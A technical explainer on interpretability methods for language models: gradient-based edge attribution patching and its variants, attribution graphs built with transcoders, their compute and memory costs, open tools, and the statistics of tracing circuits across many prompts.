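The approximation fails when the gradient at the clean value is very different from the average slope between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the output is f(a) = min(a, 2), which rises with the activation a until a reaches 2 and is flat after that. Let the clean value be 4 and the corrupted value 0. Patching takes the output from 2 to 0, so the exact effect is −2. But the curve is flat at 4, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. Using the gradient at the corrupted value instead gives 1 × (0 − 4) = −4, twice the exact effect.

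Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on measuring which inputs matter to a network, averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. The estimated effect is 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, which equals the exact effect.

Hanna and colleagues built this into EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in even steps, for example four fifths "Dallas" and one fifth "Oakland", and compute the gradient at each blend. Let a₀ be the activation on the clean prompt and a₅ its value on the corrupted prompt, with a₁ to a₄ in between, and let g₀ to g₄ be the gradients at the first five of these points. Then

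EAP = g₀ × (a₅ − a₀)

EAP-IG = (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 5 × (a₅ − a₀)

With K steps, EAP-IG averages K gradients, and with one step it is the same as EAP. If the activation in the example falls evenly from 4 to 0, the five gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and EAP-IG gives 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to −2.

Five steps make the gradient work five times as expensive. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks and found little improvement beyond three, so they chose five to leave a margin. Simply averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did nearly as well, with EAP-IG ahead on only one of six tasks. (In the example, that average gives exactly −2, but only because the curve bends halfway along.)

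Integration also allows other measures of the output. Some researchers prefer KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones, because it suits any task. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so every gradient there is zero too. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blended prompts. However, Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences when a model's probability for some token was rounded to zero, so they reported logit and probability differences instead.

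### Conductance

An activation can move unevenly even when the prompts are blended in even steps, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Suppose the activation takes the values 4, 3.9, 3.8, 3.7, 1.9 and 0 over the five steps. Only the last of the five gradients is 1, so EAP-IG gives 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8, although the exact effect is still −2. The error arises because EAP-IG weights all five gradients equally, while the activation covers nearly the whole distance in the last two steps.

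The method that Wu and colleagues propose, conductance-based EAP or CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

CEAP = g₀ × (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ × (a₂ − a₁) + … + g₄ × (a₅ − a₄)

Here this comes to 1 × (0 − 1.9) = −1.9. As the number of steps increases, CEAP approaches −2, while EAP-IG approaches about −0.84 if the activation moves evenly within each of the original steps. Wu and colleagues run the steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, which reverses the sign.

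They also prove that CEAP ranks parts correctly by the size of their patching effect whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. EAP-IG can get the order wrong. In their counterexample, the true effects of two branches are 2/3 and 1, but integrated gradients scores them at 10/9 and 1. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Later components of a transformer process the output of earlier ones, so a transformer is not a sum of separate branches, and the proof doesn't settle which method works better in practice. In experiments on four models, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the team drew new prompts, but they didn't consistently reproduce the models' behaviour better. The team ran both methods with 200 steps, which takes 40 times as much gradient computation as five-step EAP-IG, so the experiments don't show whether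 CEAP is worth using with only a few steps.

### Attention and cancellation

Saturation is especially common in attention heads. A head converts its scores for the positions into weights that sum to 1, and once nearly all the weight is on one position, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. Suppose the score for "Dallas" is 7 above that of the only other position, which gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.999. With the key from the corrupted prompt, the score is 1 below the other and the weight drops to 0.27, a change of −0.73. The gradient at the clean prompt predicts a change of only −0.007.

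Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. On one prompt pair about cities in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found that most of the attention-head effects the plain method missed were in queries and keys, and the fix recovered many of them.

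Estimates can also fail when a component influences the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −1.98 instead of −1.8, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To keep opposing effects from cancelling, Kramár and colleagues use a procedure they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer gives the head in the example an estimate of 2.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.02. They divide the total of 2.2 by 11 rather than 12, to make up for the zero, which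 gives 0.2. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but a head with two large opposing effects will no longer look irrelevant. The procedure requires one extra backward pass per layer and loses the sign of the effect.

The two fixes together make up AtP\*. It scores components rather than edges.

Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the ordinary gradients in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. For an activation function, one such coefficient is the ratio of output to input. In the saturation example, the ratio at the clean value is 2/4 = 0.5, which gives the exact effect of −2 without any extra steps because the corrupted value and its output are both zero. With other corrupted values, the ratio can also give the wrong effect. Méloux and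 colleagues list relevance patching among the best-performing alternatives to the EAP family.

### How the methods compare

Early tests showed that gradient methods could find good circuits even when their scores for individual edges were inaccurate. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. Across three tasks, EAP was better overall at recovering circuits that researchers had previously found by hand. But in the small model where Syed and colleagues could check EAP's scores against exact patching, the two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27).

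Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small in 2024. On all six tasks, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact scores, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's typical error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. It was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so edges.

Those few edges can determine whether a circuit works. On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG included the missing edge and did much better. But on the sentences about Mary and John, exact patching soon found circuits that retained more than 80 percent of the model's behaviour, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 percent.

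The most useful current comparison comes from *MIB*, which covers four models and four tasks. Its main test measures faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The score is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop then invited teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. The table shows selected results from both papers. The first three columns are for the task with two names, and the last is for a set of hard school science questions.

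| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Edge selection with a sign filter (shared task) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not run |

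EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average score among the benchmark's original methods. Blending activations instead of prompts is competitive, but it needs separate passes for each layer. Plain EAP does well given how little compute it needs, and it had the best score of all on the science questions.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. *MIB* suggests this may be because the team had to run it on fewer examples. If so, rough estimates from many prompts can be more useful than exact measurements from a few, although the benchmark did not test this separately. It may also be because exact patching measures each edge alone, while the faithfulness test removes thousands of edges together, but gradient methods have the same limitation. The scores measure how well a whole circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not how accurately a method estimates the effect of any one edge.

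The entries to the shared task mostly refined existing scores. One team averaged the scores from several versions of EAP and from a method that learns which edges to remove. Another team, whose results are in the last row, noticed that some edges had positive scores on some prompts and negative on others. They resampled the training prompts many times, removed edges with inconsistent signs, and made other changes to edge selection. These changes gave some of the best results, but not reliably. For example, on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama, the team scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

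The EAP family is still the usual baseline. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that scores the model's parts without corrupted prompts. The method averages the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, then looks for gradient directions shared across prompts. A head scores highly if it accounts for much of those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the method matched or beat the EAP family. But it can't replace effect scores, because it gives one ranking for the whole set of prompts and does not score edges.

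### Screening first, then patching

Gradient estimates take little compute and exact patching is reliable, so it makes sense to estimate first and then patch. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. Kramár and colleagues patch components exactly in descending order of their estimates, which removes false positives. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to look for effects that the estimates missed.

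For 1,000 prompt pairs on GPT-2 small, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Score all 32,491 edges on every pair with five-step EAP-IG.
2. Patch the 300 edges with the highest scores exactly, on every pair.
3. Draw 3,000 of the other edges at random and patch each one exactly on 100 pairs.

Before the third step, the researcher should decide how large an exact effect has to be to count, for example 1 percent of the average gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If none of the 3,000 sampled edges reaches this threshold, then by a standard rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of edges outside the top 300 that reach it is about 3 divided by the sample size. This is 0.1 percent, or about 32 of the 32,191 edges.

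Patching only 300 random edges on all 1,000 pairs would take the same number of passes but raise the limit to 1 percent, or about 320 edges, so there could be as many missed edges as candidates. Using fewer pairs makes each edge's score noisier, so the 100 pairs should cover every phrasing in the battery. It would also make sense to sample more heavily from edges into queries and keys, where gradients are known to fail, and to weight the results accordingly.

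Patching many parts at once, as Kramár and colleagues do, takes less compute than patching each one separately. If the researcher patches a random half of the remaining edges and the output barely changes, probably none of those edges has a large effect. Two large effects could cancel, but they are unlikely to cancel in every random half. This is a good way to rule out missed large effects, but less useful for finding which edge is responsible when the output does change.

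The table compares the number of passes for 1,000 pairs, assuming that the researcher saves and reuses the clean and corrupted runs:

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,493,000 | 0 |
| EAP | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| CEAP, 200 steps | 201,000 | 200,000 |
| AtP\* (components only) | fewer than 4,000 | 13,000 |
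| EAP-IG, then 300 candidates and 3,000 random edges | 606,000 | 5,000 |

Exact patching accounts for nearly all the computation in the last row, which still requires less than 2 percent as many forward passes as the first. Patching fewer edges would therefore save more time than taking fewer gradient steps.

### Batching, caching and what to store

A graphics processor can run many prompts at once, and one backward pass can compute the gradients for all of them. The researcher adds up the prompts' logit differences and computes the gradient of the total. Each prompt's internal values affect only its own logit difference, so each prompt still gets its own gradients. Averaging the logit differences instead of adding them makes every gradient too small by a factor of the batch size.

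Prompts that share a phrasing and have the same number of tokens are easiest to batch. Padding shorter prompts to a common length also works, but then the same position can hold "Dallas" in one prompt and "containing" in another, which matters if the researcher wants scores by position.

Saved activations can also speed up exact patching. A patch on an edge into layer 9 changes nothing before layer 9, so the run can start there from the saved clean values. In GPT-2 small, most edges end in the later layers because later components have more possible senders. By the count above, starting each run at the receiving layer would cut the computation by nearly two thirds. For a 15-token prompt, the saved outputs of all heads and MLP blocks take up about 7 megabytes, so it is better to process one batch at a time and discard the activations afterwards.

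The scores for 32,491 edges and 1,000 pairs take up only 130 megabytes at 4 bytes per number, which is small enough to keep, but common implementations save only an average. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies EAP to a language model that isn't a transformer, describes the usual method of summing the scores over token positions and vector entries, then averaging over the batch. Skipping the averaging keeps a score for every prompt and requires no extra passes.

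Averaging over prompts can hide effects that differ in sign. An edge that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, just like an edge that does nothing. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values instead, which gives the first edge a score of 1. But random errors then no longer cancel, so an edge with no real effect also gets a positive score if its estimates are noisy. A researcher who saves the scores for each prompt can calculate both averages and examine the edges where they differ. The shared-task team's sign filter also requires these scores.

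Méloux and colleagues found that gradient estimates vary more from prompt to prompt, relative to their mean, than exact effects do, so some of the apparent differences between prompts are estimation errors. The file should therefore record whether each score is exact or estimated. If it also includes each pair's details and its clean and corrupted logit differences, a researcher can compare groups of prompts without running the model again.

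## Tracing features on every prompt: method, training cost and memory

Effect scores can show that an MLP block matters to the Dallas prompt, but not whether the block supplies "Texas". Attribution graphs can provide that finer detail. Once a model has transcoders, computing a graph takes seconds or minutes, so a researcher can trace a large set of prompts. Training the transcoders takes much more compute. The graphs are also more complete for some prompts than for others.

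### Building one graph

Ameisen and colleagues designed the procedure, which has six steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its internal values.
2. Substitute transcoders for the MLP blocks and note which features are active.
3. Add an error node for each layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoders' approximation of it.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. (Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector.)
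5. Work backwards from the likeliest next tokens, and then from the features. One backward pass from a node gives the edges into it from all earlier nodes.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After step 3, the substitute model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. This says nothing about the quality of the transcoders, because the error nodes make up for whatever they miss. Step 4 makes every direct interaction between features linear, so the earlier formula for two features at the same token extends to features at different tokens:

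edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An edge's weight is the sum of the contributions of every direct route from what the source writes to what the target reads. Contributions through attention heads depend on the frozen attention weights, so these contributions change from prompt to prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

For example, take a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4, a "Texas" feature and the logit for "Austin". The figures are invented.

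| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Texas" → "Austin" | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If nothing else feeds the "Texas" feature, its activation is 2. The two edges into "Austin" add up to 5, of which 4 comes through "Texas" and 1 through the shortcut.

Now suppose that an error node, which stands for what the transcoders miss, adds 1 to "Texas". The activation of "Texas" rises to 3, its edge into "Austin" rises to 6, and the total input to "Austin" becomes 7. To measure a node's influence, the pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and converts it to a share of the target's incoming total. It then multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output and adds the products. The error node supplies 1/3 of "Texas", which supplies 6/7 of "Austin", so its influence is 1/3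 × 6/7 = 0.29. "Dallas" supplies 1/7 of "Austin" directly and 2/3 of "Texas", so its influence is 1/7 + 2/3 × 6/7 = 0.71.

By default, the algorithm keeps the top nodes that account for 80 percent of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains. These thresholds typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The edges are exact only for the substitute model. To test how well they describe the original, Ameisen and colleagues ran 20 prompts through an 18-layer research model, removed each feature in the prompts' graphs, and measured the change in later features. The effects predicted from the graphs ranked in roughly the same order as the measured ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the differences between the two models' responses grew considerably over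 several layers.

### GPU-hours for 2,000 prompts

Edge attribution patching needs one backward pass per prompt pair, whereas an attribution graph needs one for every node the researcher traces, which adds up over large sets of prompts. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether models in the open Qwen-3 family choose words in advance. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model may need to have chosen "accountant" already. They traced 1,229 prompts from three tasks, two in English and one in Spanish, on each of five models, producing more than 6,000 graphs.

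Generating a graph took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. These times depend on a limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph. The software traces the most influential nodes, re-estimating each node's influence as it goes.

For 2,000 prompts, assume that one GPU traces one prompt at a time, at 5 seconds each for the small model and 90 seconds for the large one:

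- 0.6B model: 2,000 × 5 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 GPU-hours
- 14B model: 2,000 × 90 seconds = 180,000 seconds, or 50 GPU-hours

The 5-second figure is a guess at what "seconds" means. For the large model, the reported range works out to 33 to 67 GPU-hours. Hanna and Ameisen report that their whole study took about one day on an H200, a GPU with about 140 GB of memory. At one minute per graph, their 1,229 graphs for the 14B model alone would take 20 hours, so the lower end of the range seems more likely for short prompts like theirs. These totals exclude interventions, and tracing the corrupted prompts as well would double them.

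### Training the transcoders

The Qwen-3 study used per-layer transcoders, each of which reproduces one MLP block. Cross-layer transcoders take far more memory. Each layer has one encoder, which computes the features, and a separate decoder for writing to that layer and to each later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. With 65,536 features per layer, the parameters come to:

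- encoders: 16 × 65,536 × 2,048 = 2.1 billion
- decoders: 136 × 65,536 × 2,048 = 18.3 billion

The transcoder is many times larger than the billion-parameter model it imitates. A 32-layer model of the same width would need 528 decoders, nearly four times as many as the 16-layer model. Per-layer transcoders for the 16-layer model would have only 16 decoders and 4.3 billion parameters in total.

Training takes even more memory, because the standard training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for the parameters, but that the averages generally need 32-bit numbers. The transcoder above therefore needs 41 GB for its parameters and another 163 GB for Adam's averages, while an H100 GPU typically has 80 GB. Draye and colleagues divided the features among eight H100s and trained on 300 million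 tokens in 17 hours, or 136 GPU-hours.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two larger models from Google. A transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 H100-hours. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 H100-hours. Spread over 2,000 graphs, the 210 hours come to 6.3 H100-minutes per graph, so training a new transcoder makes more sense for a large battery of prompts than for a single graph.

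The training data also takes up space. For every token, the transcoder needs the input and output of each MLP block. In Llama-3.2-1B, at 2 bytes per number, that is

16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A billion tokens therefore need about 131 TB, which agrees with the more than 130 TB that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report. Draye and colleagues report about 20 TB for 300 million tokens, roughly half of what this calculation implies. They compressed the data to around 4 TB. Their compression stores each number in one byte, which introduces a 12.5 percent reconstruction error.

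Researchers can compute activations during training instead of storing them, but then they can't shuffle the tokens thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, while Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final transcoder.

### Cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons

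The replacement score, one measure of a graph's quality, is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the invented example, it is 0.71 if the "Dallas" feature comes entirely from the token "Dallas". A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit when a graph explains most of the inputs to important nodes but cannot trace them all the way back to the tokens.

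Ameisen and colleagues compare example graphs from their 18-layer model, using 10 million features of each type. The two scores below come from one prompt and the path lengths from another:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score (first prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness (first prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length from tokens to output (second prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

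On the first prompt, the per-layer and cross-layer graphs have nearly the same completeness, but the per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score. Longer paths may partly explain this, since each extra step can introduce an error node. Cross-layer transcoders also had better average scores on a set of 260 prompts.

Cross-layer graphs are shorter partly because they merge repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But it hides a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If the real model works that way, the simpler graph is less accurate.

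Cross-layer transcoders also seem to be worth their extra parameters. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, the cross-layer ones still generally did better, though not dramatically. Even good ones are far from perfect replacements for the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their best one for the 18-layer model without error nodes, it predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

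Raw neurons need no dictionary training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either type of transcoder, but they selected the neurons only by how active each one was. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues select them by relevance patching instead. Relevance patching scores all the neurons in one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients takes ten.

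Like attribution graphs, the method freezes attention and normalisation, but it also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. It also halves the gradient, because each neuron in a Llama model multiplies two numbers computed from the same input, which would otherwise double the total. For example, if both numbers equal x and x is 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives 18 instead of 9.

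The team tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating its MLP blocks. Treating the values inside the MLP block as neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than treating the entries of its output vector as neurons.

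Neurons are also convenient for comparing prompts, because they don't depend on which dictionary has been trained. The team varied one neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether transcoders or neurons are better for a battery. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons selected by activity, and Arora and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with neurons selected by gradient, but neither group compared transcoders with gradient-selected neurons on the same prompts. If good transcoders already exist for a model, it makes sense to use them and check some of the results with neurons. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with neurons, which take less compute.

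### What gets worse across a battery

A researcher who studies one prompt can choose one with a clear graph. Across a battery of prompts, graph quality varies, and it may correlate with what the researcher wants to measure.

Error nodes are the most obvious problem. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. In the capitals battery, a transcoder might have a good "Texas" feature but no "Wyoming" feature. The graph for Casper, Wyoming, would then show no step for the state even if the model used one.

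Hanna and Ameisen ran into this ambiguity in a task where the model had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many animals were left. They found features for the coming number more often when it was 1, 2 or 3, but could not tell whether the model represents small numbers differently or the transcoders failed to capture the larger ones. A researcher should therefore record "no state feature found" separately from "no state step", and check whether the replacement score is lower for prompts where no state feature was found.

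Freezing attention can also leave the most important part of a computation out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the preceding word was also "Aunt". On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the letter "B" being copied from the right option, but not how the model selected that option. Graphs for many such questions could all look alike and still miss the main step. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features and the pairs of features that direct them.

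The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt in tokens, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of that length. At 100 active features per token, a 15-token prompt has 1,500 feature nodes, and a 75-token prompt reaches the limit of 7,500. The software leaves out a growing share of the features in prompts longer than that, so they are not strictly comparable with shorter ones.

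Finally, transcoders can break one general mechanism into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues explain why this happens with the lookup-table features in addition. Suppose a feature reads two digits directly and should be active whenever they add up to 5. Its input is one contribution from the first digit plus one from the second. Together, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both of the first two, it must also be active on at least one of the others, which add up to 4 and 6. The computation therefore needs an intermediate step, which the transcoder provides through features for particular combinations of digits. If the real model uses a smoother geometric method, these features will make its behaviour look more piecemeal than it is.

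Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the ordinary word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features from larger dictionaries tended to be more specific. Counting how often one exact feature recurs across a set of prompts would therefore make a mechanism look less consistent than it is.

### What to store for each graph

The same features may not recur across prompts, so the saved graphs should also let a researcher compare features by role. Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule to do this. They counted a feature as representing the planned word if it was active at the last token and either it promoted that word or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. A similar rule could identify state features in the capitals battery.

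For each graph, it is worth saving:

- the prompt, its tokens, and its city, state and phrasing in the battery
- the versions of the model, transcoders and software, and all settings
- each feature's layer, number, token position, activation and influence
- the edges before pruning
- the output tokens that the graph explains, with their probabilities
- the replacement and completeness scores, and whether the graph reached the node limit

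Token positions should have labels such as "last token of the city", since position numbers don't match across phrasings. If the activations are saved separately from the edges, the researcher can also recover the weights by dividing each edge by its source's activation. The weights show whether an edge is stronger because its source was more active or because the attention pattern changed.

The unpruned edges matter because a feature missing from a pruned graph may have been just below the threshold. Pruning again takes little time, but recomputing the edges means repeating the backward passes. At 4 bytes per number, a full table of edges among 1,500 features takes 9 MB, or 18 GB for 2,000 prompts. At the limit of 7,500 features, the table takes 225 MB, or 450 GB for the same number of prompts. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space for their study, which includes space for the models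 and transcoders.

A graph normally shows only active features, so it can't show that the model gave an answer because a feature was suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, "Michael Batkin". Every prompt in a battery already has a corrupted partner, so saving the activations of all features active on either prompt allows the same comparison for every pair.

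### Open tools and the models they support

The main open tool is *circuit-tracer*, which computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions. To save GPU memory, it keeps the transcoders' large decoders on disk until they are needed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. As of November 2025, they had tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

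Its range has since grown. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page from which Python users install the library, lists these ready-made transcoders:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoder type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | Both |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | Both |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

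Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, and Hansen links to a set for Qwen-3 that also works with *circuit-tracer*.

Neuronpedia reports that the library can now handle any model in Transformers, a widely used Python package, if the user writes a short file that maps the model's parts. The user also needs transcoders for that model. This extension relies on a second engine, nnsight, which Gemma-3 also requires. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues described that engine in 2025 as slower and experimental, so the running times for Qwen-3 may underestimate those for Gemma-3.

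Researchers who need to train their own transcoders can use *CLT-Forge*, which passes the results to *circuit-tracer*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers separate libraries for training cross-layer transcoders and computing graphs. Arora and colleagues have published code for tracing neurons without transcoders, which they demonstrated on Llama 3.1 8B. The code computes gradients one after another, which leaves much of the GPU idle, but it doesn't have to load a dictionary into memory.

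## What a larger sample adds as statistical evidence

To combine the effect scores for every edge on every prompt into one circuit, researchers usually average each edge's scores over the battery and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues point out that this makes the circuit a statistical estimate. The averages come from a sample of prompt pairs, not the whole population, so another sample would give slightly different averages and perhaps a different circuit.

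Testing more prompts puts a tighter limit on how often a pathway could be absent and makes the averages more precise. It helps less with determining exactly which edges belong in the circuit.

### How often a pathway could be absent

Suppose that the route through the state is absent on a share p of all capital questions. The chance that n independent prompts all show the route is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

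upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model uses the state on every sampled prompt, the sample size sets an upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the share of questions where it doesn't. The Dallas graph, treated as a random sample of one, gives a limit of 95 percent, so it is compatible with a model that uses the state on only one question in twenty. The limit falls to about 3 percent with 100 prompts and about 0.1 percent with 3,000.

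A sample can be useful even if a pathway doesn't appear on every prompt. If the pathway appears on 90 of 100 independent prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 82 to 95 percent. At 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88 to 92 percent.

A larger set of prompts is also more likely to include exceptions. If the route is absent on 1 percent of questions, 10 prompts have about a 10 percent chance of including such a question, and 100 prompts have about a 63 percent chance. A researcher may learn more from studying one exception than from another hundred confirmations.

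All these figures are valid only if the researcher drew the prompts at random from the population and can reliably tell whether the pathway is there. Neither condition holds for prompts chosen because their graphs were clear.

### How precise the averages are

An edge's average effect is uncertain because its score varies from prompt to prompt. The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses this variation as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the size of their mean. The standard error, which is the typical error in an average due to the choice of sample, shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts:

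standard error as a share of the mean = CV / √n

| Independent prompts | Upper limit on absence, if the pathway always appears | Relative standard error, CV 0.5 | Relative standard error, CV 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 200% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.7% |

An edge with a CV of 2 needs 16 times as many prompts as an edge with a CV of 0.5 for the same precision.

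Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small. They patched every edge exactly on every prompt for two tasks, the two-name task and one that requires completing a date with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's exact scores was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5. With plain EAP, the CV was often above 1. EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

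The team concludes that finding stable edges from a finite sample is "statistically precarious". That seems too pessimistic about the averages. Even with a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a relative standard error of only about 3 percent. But more prompts reduce only random error. If the gradient underestimates an edge's effect by 30 percent on every prompt, the average will also be about 30 percent too low, however many prompts are used.

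### Why 2,000 prompts can count as 96

These formulas assume independent prompts, but the prompts in a battery are rarely independent. In the capitals battery, each of the ten phrasings appears in 200 prompts. If one phrasing makes an edge unusually important, it does so in all 200.

The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. Here it is the share of the total variance in an edge's scores that comes from differences between phrasings. With m prompts per phrasing,

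effective sample size = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation)

For a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the averages are only as precise as they would be with about 2,000 / 20.9 ≈ 96 independent prompts. For an edge with a CV of 2, the relative standard error rises from 4.5 to about 20 percent. If the state pathway appeared on all 2,000 prompts, and its presence were correlated to the same degree, the upper limit on how often it is absent would be roughly 3 percent instead of 0.15 percent.

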